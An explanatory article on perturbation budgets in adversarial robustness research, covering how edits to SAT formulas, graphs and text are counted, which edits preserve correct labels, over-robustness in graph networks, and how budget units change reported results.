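# Perturbation Budgets for Structured Inputs: How Many Edits Flip a Learned Classifier

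## What an edit, a budget and a flipped prediction are

A perturbation budget limits how many parts of an input an attacker may change. Testing a trained classifier under different budgets shows how many changes it takes to produce a wrong answer. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) tested NeuroSAT, a neural network that predicts whether a logical formula has a solution. An attacker who changed 0.2% of a formula's basic symbols could push accuracy on solvable formulas below 50%, while random changes over the same range of budgets barely affected it.

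A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Neural classifiers usually compute a score for every label and output the label with the highest score. A structured input, such as a formula, a graph or a text, consists of discrete parts with relations between them. An edit is one permitted change to one part. The budget, written Δ, is the largest number of edits the attacker may make to one input, or the largest share of its parts the attacker may change.

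### A formula, a graph and a sentence

Propositional logic builds formulas out of variables that are either true or false. In conjunctive normal form (CNF), a literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and the formula joins clauses with "and". An assignment of truth values satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause, and a formula with such an assignment is satisfiable. Geisler and colleagues give this small example, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

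(v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ ¬v₃) ∧ (v₁ ∨ v₃)

Setting v₁ true, v₂ false and v₃ true satisfies the formula. Deleting v₁ from the second clause is one edit, and it leaves (v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ ¬v₃) ∧ (v₃). The same assignment still satisfies this formula, so a classifier that now answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong.

The formula can also be written as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each possible literal (six here), a column for each clause, and a 1 wherever the literal occurs in the clause. An edit changes one entry in the table. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2019) presents NeuroSAT, which takes the same information as a network of literal nodes and clause nodes. Connected nodes exchange vectors for a few dozen rounds, then each literal node outputs a number, called its vote. The average vote gives the prediction.

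Their training data also shows why robustness can't simply mean never changing the answer. The data consists of pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that differ only in the negation of a single literal. In a formula with 40 variables, that is one literal out of about a thousand. A classifier that gives both formulas in a pair the same label must be wrong about one of them.

In node classification, the classifier receives a whole graph with labels on some of its nodes and predicts labels for the rest. Suppose four research papers, A to D, are joined by an edge wherever one cites another, giving the edges A–B, B–C and C–D. A and B are labelled "biology", D is labelled "physics", and the classifier has to label C. A graph neural network combines C's own features, such as which words occur in the paper, with information from its neighbours. Deleting the edge B–C is one edit. Adding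 an edge B–D is also one edit, and it can change C's predicted label without touching C, because information travels more than one step. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), the first work on such attacks, covered both edits at the target node and edits that reach it through other nodes. For counting edits, the input is the graph together with the one node whose prediction might flip.

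The last example is a sentence from a film review, "the plot is stale", which a classifier has to label as praise or complaint. Here the parts are characters. Inserting a "t" gives "the plott is stale", which is still a complaint, though misspelt. Inserting a "b" gives "the plot is stable", which is hardly a complaint any more. Both are single edits, so a reader has to understand the sentence to tell which one changes its meaning. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, one of the main difficulties in attacking text classifiers is that edits are discrete and have to respect what the text means.

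### Counting the edits

When an edited input has the same layout as the original, the edits are easy to count with the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. The machine learning literature usually writes this count as L₀. It suits formulas with a fixed set of variables and clauses, and graphs with a fixed set of nodes, because both can be written as tables of fixed size.

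The same change can count as one edit or two, so each paper's convention needs checking. Replacing v₁ with ¬v₁ in a clause changes two cells of the table, one for each literal, so the single negation that separates NeuroSAT's training pairs counts as two edits by Hamming distance. Similarly, an undirected edge appears twice in a graph's table of connections, as A–B and B–A, so *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) writes a budget of Δ edges as an L₀ distance of at most 2Δ. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) counts each pair of nodes once, plus any changes to node features, so its Δ needs no factor of two.

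Hamming distance is defined only for strings of equal length, so it can't compare "the plot is stale", which has 17 characters, with "the plott is stale", which has 18. Padding the end of the shorter string with a blank makes the lengths equal, but the extra "t" has moved everything after it one place to the right, so a position-by-position comparison finds 10 differences where the attacker made one change. The same problem can occur when the edits leave the length unchanged. "Stale" and "tales" differ in all five positions, yet moving the "s" from the front to the back takes only one deletion and one insertion.

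Edit distance solves this problem. The edit distance from x to x′ is the smallest number of allowed operations that turns x into x′, where the operations are normally deleting, inserting and substituting a single element. With all three allowed, it is called the Levenshtein distance, and "the plott is stale" is at distance 1 from the original. The distance depends on which operations are allowed. If the attacker can only delete, one edit turns "stable" into "stale", but no number of edits turns it back. Because the distance can depend on direction, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) write it with an arrow in *AdaptDel*.

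The difference matters in practice for malware detection, where the input is a program as a sequence of bytes. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del* that earlier guarantees based on Hamming distance covered attackers who overwrite bytes but not attackers who insert or delete them, which real attackers do. An attack on a formula can also add clauses, which adds columns to the table. Geisler and colleagues gave that attack a separate budget of 25% extra clauses, with as many literals per clause as the original has on average.

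Most research on budgets began with images, where the usual budget, set under the L∞ norm, caps how much the intensity of any one pixel may change but lets all the pixels change at once. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) adopted this budget in its model of the attacker. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made an image classifier err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer could see. A literal can't be changed by a small amount because it is either in a clause or not, so a budget for formulas has to count changes.

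### The attack as an optimisation

Write f for the classifier, x for the original input, x′ for an edited one, y′ for the correct label of x′, and d for the chosen distance. The attack is then a maximisation:

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y′) over all permitted x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ Δ

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. The formula uses y′ instead of the original label y because some edits change the correct label, and the attacker gains nothing if the classifier's new answer is right.

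Ngo and colleagues define the classification margin as the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the wrong labels. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong, so an attacker can use the negative of the margin as the loss to maximise. If the lowest margin achievable within Δ edits is still above zero, no permitted set of Δ edits flips the prediction.

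Solving this exactly is infeasible for inputs of realistic size. A formula with 40 variables has 80 possible literals, and with about 200 clauses its table has some 16,000 cells. There are roughly 128 million ways to choose two cells to change, and about 3 × 10³⁵ ways to choose ten. The rules of the attack exclude some of these choices, but far too few to make the list short.

The same problem can be turned around. Instead of fixing the budget and maximising the damage, fix the damage and minimise the budget:

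k(x) = the smallest d(x, x′) over all permitted x′ for which f(x′) ≠ y′

The minimum edit count of an input x is the smallest number of permitted edits that changes the classifier's prediction on x. It depends on the input, the classifier and the rule for which edits are permitted. If an attack flips the prediction with 7 edits, the minimum is at most 7. A lower bound requires a proof, because when an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded.

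### From edit counts to an accuracy curve

Studies rarely list minimum edit counts one by one. They report accuracy at a given budget, or a curve of accuracy against budget, an idea that *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) put forward as a way to see robustness whole. The curve and the edit counts hold the same information about a test set. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the ideal curve as the share of test inputs whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than the budget. In terms of edits:

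accuracy at budget Δ = share of test inputs with k(x) > Δ

A budget of Δ allows *up to* Δ edits, so any edits that flip a prediction at a budget of 3 are also allowed at 4. A perfect search therefore flips the prediction for x at every budget from k(x) upwards and at none below it. If the classifier starts out right on every input, the accuracy lost by budget Δ equals the share of inputs with k(x) ≤ Δ, which is the cumulative distribution of the minimum edit counts.

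In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels five inputs correctly, and flipping its predictions takes at least 1, 1, 2, 6 and 20 edits, respectively. A weaker search finds flips at 1, 3, 2 and 9 edits for the first four inputs and finds none for the fifth.

| Budget | Inputs flipped by a perfect search | Accuracy, perfect search | Accuracy, weaker search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
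| 1 | 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 5 | 0% | 20% |

The weaker search can overstate the number of edits needed to flip a prediction but never understate it, so the accuracy it measures is never below the true accuracy. Measured curves can therefore make the classifier look more robust than it is. At a budget of 3 the two columns happen to agree, so testing only at that budget would not reveal that the weaker search had overstated any edit counts.

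Accuracy under the perfect search first drops below 50% at a budget of 2, which is the median of the five counts. The mean is 6, mostly because one input needs 20 edits. The budget at which accuracy falls below half therefore describes the typical input, not the inputs that need many more edits. This budget also depends on the accuracy before any edits. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, assign distance zero to inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, so these inputs lower the accuracy curve from the start. The effect is substantial for NeuroSAT, because the original model correctly classified only 73% of satisfiable 40-variable formulas before any attack.

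Two classifiers can change rank as the budget grows. If a rival classifier needed exactly 3 edits on all five inputs, it would score 100% at a budget of 2 and 0% at a budget of 3, while the first classifier scores 40% at both. Risse and colleagues found the same thing in real image classifiers. When each pixel could move by 1/255 of the intensity range, a model trained on attacked images had an error rate of 38%, against 43% for a model trained with a special robust loss. At 4/255 the order reversed, with error rates of 68% and 57%, so no single budget would have ranked the two fairly.

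### What the attacker may change and see

So far the attacker has edited the input to a fixed classifier after training, which NIST calls an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data before the classifier learns from it. On graphs, both attacks can use the same edits. Mujkanovic and colleagues write both as the same maximisation over edited graphs, except that evasion keeps the parameters learned from the clean graph, while poisoning retrains them on each edited graph.

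Ngo and colleagues tested both evasion and poisoning on Cora, a standard test graph, with a budget of one edit per target node. The attack Nettack made an ordinary graph network misclassify 29.6% of the target nodes by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning. Retraining alone may explain part of the difference, because the network had classified all the targets correctly beforehand and a fifth of them were chosen for having the smallest margins. The minimum edit count defined above applies to evasion because it requires a fixed classifier.

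Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can find promising edits by computing gradients, which estimate how much a slight change to each part of the input would change the loss. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores or just the label. Grey-box attackers fall in between. In the experiments of Ngo and colleagues, they know the training data and labels, train a stand-in model, and use it to compute their edits.

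An attacker's access to the model affects the chance of finding the minimum edit count, but not the minimum itself. If a white-box attacker flips an input with 3 edits and a black-box attacker uses 12, the minimum for that input is at most 3.

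## Choosing edits for which the correct answer is still known

To tell whether a flipped prediction is an error, an evaluator needs y′, the correct label of the edited input. Logic can supply y′ for formulas, but there is usually no such proof for graphs and texts, and several studies have found that supposedly harmless edits often change the correct label.

### Two formulas one literal apart

Selsam and colleagues build each of NeuroSAT's training pairs by adding random clauses, which average a little over four literals, to a formula one at a time. After each addition, a conventional solver checks whether the formula still has a solution. They stop as soon as it has none. That formula is the unsatisfiable half of the pair, and negating one literal in its last clause gives the satisfiable half.

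A small case shows why one negation is always enough. Take these three clauses:

(v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ (v₁ ∨ ¬v₂) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ v₂)

Only one assignment satisfies them, the one with both variables true. Adding the clause (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₂) makes the formula unsatisfiable, because both of its literals are false under that assignment. Whenever adding a clause eliminates the last solutions, all of its literals must be false under those solutions. Negating any one literal in the clause therefore makes the formula satisfiable again. Here, changing ¬v₂ to v₂ in the last clause does this.

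Selsam and colleagues built the data this way so that the network couldn't succeed by using crude statistics, which are almost identical for the two formulas in a pair. Geisler and colleagues, who retrained NeuroSAT for their attacks, instead write that omitting the last clause gives the satisfiable formula, which would mean the two formulas differ by a whole clause. They also write that they used the official data generation, so this may just be a loose description. Either way, a few edits are enough to change the correct label.

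If an evaluator overlooks this, lets the attacker negate any one literal, and keeps using the old labels, the attacker could turn every formula into its twin. A perfect classifier would then have a measured accuracy of 0%, while a classifier that always answers "satisfiable" would score 50%.

### Three rules that settle the label of a formula

Geisler and colleagues use edit rules that let them work out the edited formula's label from what they already know about the original, because they consider it intractable to run a solver on every edited formula at realistic problem sizes. They call a rule sound if it provably gives the correct label for every edited input, and efficient if it does so without running a solver on that input.

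Their rule for satisfiable formulas, named SAT, requires one known solution. The attacker may add and delete literals freely as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that is true in that solution. The proof is short. Under the old solution, every clause still contains a true literal, so every clause is true, and so is the whole formula. Consider this example:

(v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ v₃) ∧ (¬v₂ ∨ ¬v₃)

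One solution sets v₁ and v₃ to true and v₂ to false, so its true literals are v₁, ¬v₂ and v₃. The attacker may use three deletions to reduce the formula to (v₁) ∧ (v₃) ∧ (¬v₂), which the same solution still satisfies.

Deleting v₁ from the first clause of the original formula breaks the rule, because the remaining literal, v₂, is false in the known solution. The result, (v₂) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ v₃) ∧ (¬v₂ ∨ ¬v₃), happens to have a different solution, with only v₂ true. Also deleting ¬v₁ from the middle clause gives (v₂) ∧ (v₃) ∧ (¬v₂ ∨ ¬v₃), which has no solution. An evaluator who still expected "satisfiable" would mark the correct answer as an error.

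For unsatisfiable formulas, the rule named DEL permits only deletions, and every clause must keep at least one literal. Suppose some assignment satisfied the shortened formula. It would make a remaining literal true in every clause. Each of those literals was already in the original clause, so the same assignment would satisfy the original formula, which is impossible. The four clauses from the training example illustrate this:

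(v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ (v₁ ∨ ¬v₂) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₂)

Deleting v₂ from the first clause and ¬v₁ from the last leaves (v₁) ∧ (v₁ ∨ ¬v₂) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ (¬v₂). Now v₁ must be true and v₂ false, which makes (¬v₁ ∨ v₂) false. Adding a literal, however, can create a solution. If the last clause of the original formula becomes (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₂ ∨ v₃), setting all three variables to true satisfies every clause. Negating a literal, the edit that separates the training pairs, amounts to a deletion plus an addition, so DEL excludes it too.

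The requirement to leave one literal in each clause depends on a convention. Logicians normally treat an empty clause as false because it contains no true literal, and under that rule emptying a clause could never make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. Geisler and colleagues treat an empty clause as true, which has the same effect as removing it. Under their convention, deleting both literals of the last clause leaves only the other three clauses, which have a solution.

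The ADC rule also applies to unsatisfiable formulas. It lets the attacker add, remove or rewrite clauses as long as some subset of the clauses, left intact, is unsatisfiable by itself. Such a subset is called an unsatisfiable core. Any solution to the whole formula would have to satisfy the core too, so no solution can exist. In the following formula, the first three clauses form a core:

(v₁) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ (¬v₂) ∧ (v₂ ∨ v₃)

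The attacker can delete the fourth clause, replace it with (¬v₃) or add new clauses after it, and the formula stays unsatisfiable. Adding v₃ to the third clause breaks the rule, and the formula then has a solution with all three variables true. In their experiments, Geisler and colleagues leave all the original clauses in place and only add new ones, so they don't need to look for a core.

These rules guarantee that the label stays correct, but they also forbid some edits that would preserve it. Deleting v₁ in the SAT example left a satisfiable formula, yet the rule forbids it because the evaluator's one known solution no longer works. If that deletion were the only single edit that changed the classifier's prediction, the minimum edit count under the rule would be higher than the minimum over all label-preserving edits.

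A sound attack requires knowing the correct label after the edit, even if that label has changed. Adding the clauses (v₁) and (¬v₁) makes any formula unsatisfiable, so an attacker could make that edit and use "unsatisfiable" as the new label. Geisler and colleagues mention this kind of edit but keep the label constant in their attacks on formulas. In their route-planning attacks, the shortest route changes, and they restrict where new cities can be added so that they can work out the new route from the old one.

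Some edits preserve satisfiability for any formula, even when no solution or core is known. Examples are reordering the clauses, swapping two variables throughout, and negating every occurrence of a variable. These edits can alter a large part of the formula's table, but Selsam and colleagues designed NeuroSAT so that its output doesn't change under them. The edits would be a fair test of a classifier that reads a formula as a sequence of symbols.

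### Graphs whose correct labels can be computed

In a citation graph, no logical rule guarantees that a biology paper is still a biology paper after it loses one link and gains two. Most attack studies have assumed that changing a few links doesn't change the correct label. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption and found that it often fails.

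Most nodes in real graphs have only a few edges, so even a small budget can replace a node's whole neighbourhood, which gives reason to doubt that its correct label stays the same. Some researchers had tried to keep attacks unnoticeable by preserving the graph's degree distribution (how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on). But Gosch and colleagues point out that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two random edges can rewire an entire graph without changing that distribution.

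They solved this by generating graphs for which they could calculate the best possible answer. They used the contextual stochastic block model, which produces random graphs whose nodes have features. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, each assigned at random to one of two equally likely classes. Every node gets 21 numerical features, drawn from a normal distribution around the centre of its class. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%. An average node therefore has about three neighbours from its own class and fewer than one from the other, which matches the citation graph Cora.

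The experiment varies K, the distance between the two class centres in standard deviations. At K = 0.1 the features are almost useless for telling the classes apart, and at K = 5 they are nearly enough without any edges. Since the process that generates the data is known, Gosch and colleagues can calculate which class is more probable given the features, edges and known labels. A classifier that always picks the more probable class is called Bayes optimal, and no classifier has a lower expected error rate. They use its answer as the correct label, both before and after an attack.

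Writing out the model's probabilities shows how edges and features compete. If the class centres are at +μ and −μ, a node with features x has these log-odds of belonging to the first class:

log-odds ≈ 2μ·x/σ² + (n₁ − n₀) × log(p/q)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the features, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of neighbours in the first and second class, and p and q are the edge probabilities within and between classes. The approximation leaves out the absent edges, whose effects nearly cancel when the classes are about equal in size. With p = 0.63% and q = 0.15%, each edge shifts the log-odds by about 1.4. The features of a first-class node contribute K²/2 on average, which is 0.5 at K = 1 and 12.5 at K = 5.

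At K = 1, a first-class node with average features, three neighbours from its own class and one from the other has log-odds of about 0.5 + 2 × 1.4 = 3.3. Two new edges to second-class nodes reduce this to 0.5, and a third reduces it to −0.9, so the correct label changes at the third edit. At K = 5, the same node would need eleven such edges.

Gosch and colleagues generated ten training graphs for each value of K and attached 1,000 test nodes to each graph, one at a time. They connected each test node to nodes of the other class and checked whether the Bayes optimal answer changed. The table gives the share of test nodes for which it changed. The budget is the number of added edges, and a node's degree is the number of edges it had before the attack.

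| K | Best accuracy from features alone | 1 edge | 3 edges | Degree | Degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 14.3% | 58.5% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

At K = 1.0, adding one edge changes the correct label of 9.1% of the nodes, and adding three changes it for 46.8%. When the budget is the node's degree plus two, the figure is 99.4%. These are lower bounds, since the experiment tried only one way of adding edges. A classifier that never changed its prediction under three-edge attacks at K = 1.0 would be wrong on almost half of these edited graphs, but a conventional evaluation would give it a perfect robustness score.

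### Robustness past the point where the label changes

Gosch and colleagues call a classifier over-robust on a node if it initially agreed with the Bayes optimal answer and then keeps its prediction after edits that change that answer. In an adversarial example, by contrast, the prediction changes while the correct label stays the same. A constant classifier has no adversarial examples because its prediction never changes, but it is over-robust on any node where it was initially right and an edit can change the correct label.

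A classifier's robustness score is the number of edge changes a prediction withstands, divided by the node's degree and averaged over the test nodes. A second score counts only the changes made before the correct label flips. Over-robustness is the percentage by which the second score is lower than the first. Suppose a node has four edges, the budget is four edits, and the classifier's prediction survives all four. If the correct label changes at the third edit, only the first two count as genuine robustness, so over-robustness for that node is 50%.

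At K = 0.5, with a budget equal to each node's degree, 30.3% of the measured robustness of a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard graph neural network, was over-robustness. This figure comes from a deliberately weak attack that linked each target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. Such links have little effect on the network's prediction, but they affect the correct label as much as any other links to that class.

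With Nettack, which picks edges to fool a particular model, the GCN's measured over-robustness at K = 0.5 fell to 11.4%. A stronger attack flips more predictions before the correct label changes, which leaves less over-robustness to measure. The 30.3% therefore depends on the attack as well as the network, though some over-robustness remains even under Nettack.

They reduced it by combining the network with label propagation, a method that spreads known labels along the edges. Each round computes new class scores F for all nodes:

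Fₜ = α S Fₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) Y

Y contains the known labels and, for unlabelled nodes, the network's predicted probabilities. S combines the scores of each node's neighbours, scaled by how many edges the nodes have, and α sets the neighbours' weight. On its own, the network uses only the features and edges of a node's neighbours at test time, even when their labels are known. Including those labels makes new links to the other class affect the prediction more directly. The GCN's over-robustness at K = 0.5 fell from 30.3% to 20.9% under the weak attack. Test accuracy did not drop, and resistance to genuine adversarial examples often improved when the edges were informative.

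When the attack was strong enough, ranking the models by conventional robustness gave the same order as ranking them by robustness up to the label change. With weak attacks, the order could change considerably. Researchers comparing models on real graphs can therefore use a strong attack to find which of two networks is more robust, even when neither network's edit count is reliable as an absolute number.

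Over-robustness is harder to show on real data because no one can calculate the correct label. On Cora-ML, a version of the citation graph, Gosch and colleagues linked each target paper to papers from one other class. Among target papers with a single edge, the median GCN prediction withstood more than ten edits. On the synthetic graphs with K up to 3, the average number of edits needed to change a node's correct label was no greater than the node's number of edges. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most stable predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust too. This is plausible, but a paper's words may identify its topic well enough to justify keeping the label.

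Whether an unchanged prediction is a fault also depends on what the label means. Gosch and colleagues treat the class that is more probable given the edited graph as correct. But if the label records whether an account belongs to a fraudster, linking to honest users doesn't change it, and a classifier that still predicts "fraud" is right. If an attacker takes over an honest user's account, though, the new links are evidence of a real change, which an over-robust classifier would miss.

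### What readers make of edited text

For text, the correct label is the one a human reader would give. The usual word-level attack replaces words with supposed synonyms until the classifier's prediction flips, using automatic similarity scores to try to preserve the meaning. In 2020, *Elephant in the Room* reported that most attacks it examined fooled their target classifiers but did not properly preserve the original label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether the edits of two well-known attacks preserved meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

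In one example from a film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label switched from positive to negative, and many readers would also judge the edited version negative.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that the edits preserved meaning, and they added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate dropped from 86.6% to 10.6% on single-sentence film reviews, and by at least 71 percentage points on all five datasets they tried. Thresholds this strict may reject some edits that do preserve meaning, so the lower rate doesn't reflect every weakness of the classifier.

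Preserving the meaning is also different from preserving the label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern English from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. In sentiment analysis, an edit often changes what a review says without changing whether it is positive.

The largest of these reader studies asked about the label directly. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people judge short reviews, including ones edited by nine word-level attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the edited ones. The attacks differed widely:

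| Attack | Edited texts that people labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |

People did little better than chance on texts edited by BAE and CLARE. TextFooler's 85.9% was not significantly different from the result for unedited texts, even though participants rated its edits only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. That rating is consistent with Morris and colleagues' low ratings, and together the results suggest that TextFooler often changes what a review says without changing whether it is favourable, which is what matters when counting edits against a sentiment classifier.

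Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that texts with more altered words were less clear, but the number of altered words did not correlate with whether readers still chose the right label. A small word budget did not ensure that the label stayed correct, since even where a dozen edits may leave the label unchanged, a single well-chosen word can reverse it.

Smaller checks by an attack's developers tend to give better results. In *TF-Attack* (2024), ten crowd workers judged a sample of successful attacks. They correctly classified about 93% of the original IMDB film reviews and 87% of the edited ones, a gap of 6 points compared with 17 in the larger study. The developers removed outlying ratings before averaging, which may have hidden some disagreement over ambiguous texts.

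Automatic scores for preserved meaning can be far off when one word decides the correct answer. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, attacked classifiers for misinformation tasks, including one that judges whether evidence supports a claim. The automatic scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, but human annotators found that only 11% of the edited examples had kept their meaning. One edit changed "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack", and another changed a professional athlete to a professional maid. In a sample of single edits that the researchers inspected, about half introduced incorrect information and about a quarter negated the original.

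Part of the discrepancy comes from the scoring method, which splits a long text into sentences and averages their similarity, whereas the annotators judged each text as a whole. An edit can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. One task labels news articles by the bias of their source, and changing a few words doesn't change who published an article. In the fact-checking task, however, negating the claim can reverse the correct answer.

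In *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), automatic filters removed 60–80% of the attack examples before human annotators saw them, because the examples failed to fool other models or changed too many words. Of those that remained, the researchers dropped around 30–40% because annotators disagreed and around 20–30% because the label had changed. The paper also states that around 90% of the examples from most attacks either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. This is one of the most quoted figures on invalid edits, but it overstates the share of examples that annotators rejected.

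Spelling errors are less likely than synonyms to change the correct answer. Of the attacks Wang and colleagues compared, TextBugger, which inserts typos, produced the most examples that passed their filters. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that character edits preserve meaning more easily than edits to whole words or word pieces. This holds as long as readers can recover the intended word, which they probably can't if an edit turns "stale" into "stable".

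A language model used to judge whether an edit has changed the correct label may disagree with human readers. *Truth or Twist?* (2025), a study of whether such models can detect these changes, describes a news story about a baseball game. A model inserted terms such as "stock market" to change the story's topic from sports to business. A human reader may recognise the baseball player Randy Johnson and discount the insertions, while a language model may give weight to both sets of clues and choose a different label. Agreement between two models therefore doesn't establish which label people would choose.

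More recent studies build human checks into the experiment. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) covers 23 techniques for rewriting a claim in persuasive language. An annotator checked 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each technique, and the researchers dropped every technique that preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer. The 15 remaining techniques preserved it in 90.22% of cases on average, so about one in ten of their rewritten claims still failed the check.

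Filtering individual examples is more precise. *EST-PRM* (2026) tests models that grade the individual steps of a mathematical solution. Three experts checked a sample of 500 edited solutions without knowing which type of edit each contained. For step inflation, one of the edit types, the final answer was unchanged in 99.2% of cases and the reasoning remained valid in 96.4%. *EST-PRM* removed invalid solutions from the evaluation, leaving 4,687 of the 5,000.

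Discarding invalid examples after an attack only partly corrects an edit count. Suppose an attack flips 80 out of 100 correct predictions, which puts accuracy at 20%, and readers then find that 20 of the 80 edits changed the correct label. The 60 valid flips show that accuracy under attack is at most 40%. It may be lower, because the attack stopped searching on the other 20 texts once it found an invalid flip, and another edit within the same budget might have fooled the classifier without changing the label. The evaluator has to exclude the invalid edits and resume the search on those 20 texts before counting any of them as robust.

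## Choosing the unit and the size of the budget

The 40-variable formulas that Selsam and colleagues generated have about a thousand literals each, so a 0.2% budget allows two edits, just enough to negate one literal. Geisler and colleagues pushed accuracy below 50% with that budget. Their main experiments used 5%, or about 50 edits. The table converts both budgets into other units.

| Unit | Two edits | Fifty edits |
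|---|---|---|
| Share of about 1,000 literals | 0.2% | 5% |
| Share of about 16,000 cells in the formula's table | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Share of about 200 clauses, if each edit falls in a different clause | 1% | 25% |

Every row is correct, but a reader told that an attacker altered 25% of the clauses will imagine a much larger attack than a reader told that the attacker altered 0.3% of the cells.

### Fixed counts and shares

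An absolute count suits an attacker who can take a fixed number of actions, such as opening five accounts on a social network of any size. It can also be compared directly with the minimum edit count. But the same count can be a much heavier attack on a small input than on a large one. In their route-planning attacks, Geisler and colleagues add five cities to problems with 20 to 40 cities, an increase of 25% for the smallest problems and 12.5% for the largest. Every pair of cities is connected, so adding five cities to a 20-city problem adds 110 connections to the existing 190.

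A budget set as a share of the input's components grows with the input. If a 10-variable formula has about 250 literals and the number of literals grows in proportion to the number of variables, a 100-variable formula has about 2,500. A 5% budget then allows about 12 edits in the small formula and 125 in the large one. Using a share is reasonable when the evaluator wants to imitate errors that affect every component at the same rate.

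But a budget set as a share of input size can also make a classifier look worse on large inputs because the attacker gets more edits there. Suppose that flipping the prediction takes exactly 20 edits for formulas of every size. At a 5% budget, the classifier would score 100% on the 10-variable formulas and 0% on the 100-variable ones.

### Limits on the whole input and on each part

A global budget limits the total number of edits, but Gosch and colleagues point out that the attacker can distribute them without restriction, and so can concentrate them on a few nodes. The citation graph Cora has 5,278 edges, so a 5% budget allows 263 edits. An average node has about four edges, so the attacker could delete every edge of about 65 such nodes, or add ten edges to each of 26 nodes.

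This budget of 263 edits is small if the attacker spreads them over a whole graph to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. But if the attacker wants to flip the prediction for a single paper, the budget is far larger than the paper's entire neighbourhood, and enough to put the paper's correct label in doubt.

A local budget limits the edits at each node. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, used both kinds of limit. Their local budget depends on the node's degree d and on an attack strength s:

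local budget = max(d − 11 + s, 0)

They make the limit depend on a node's degree because nodes with more edges tend to be more robust. At s = 10, the attacker may change at most d − 1 edges at a node with d edges. The next table compares this rule with other local limits.

| Node's degree | Share of its edges that one edit represents | 5% of degree | Degree + 2 | max(d − 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
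| 1 | 100% | 0.05 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.2 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 5% | 1 | 22 | 19 |
| 100 | 1% | 5 | 102 | 99 |

For a node with a single edge, the limits range from zero to three edits. If s is 5, every node with six edges or fewer gets a budget of zero and counts as robust by definition. Since most nodes in real graphs have few edges, the choice of rule can determine the result for much of the test set.

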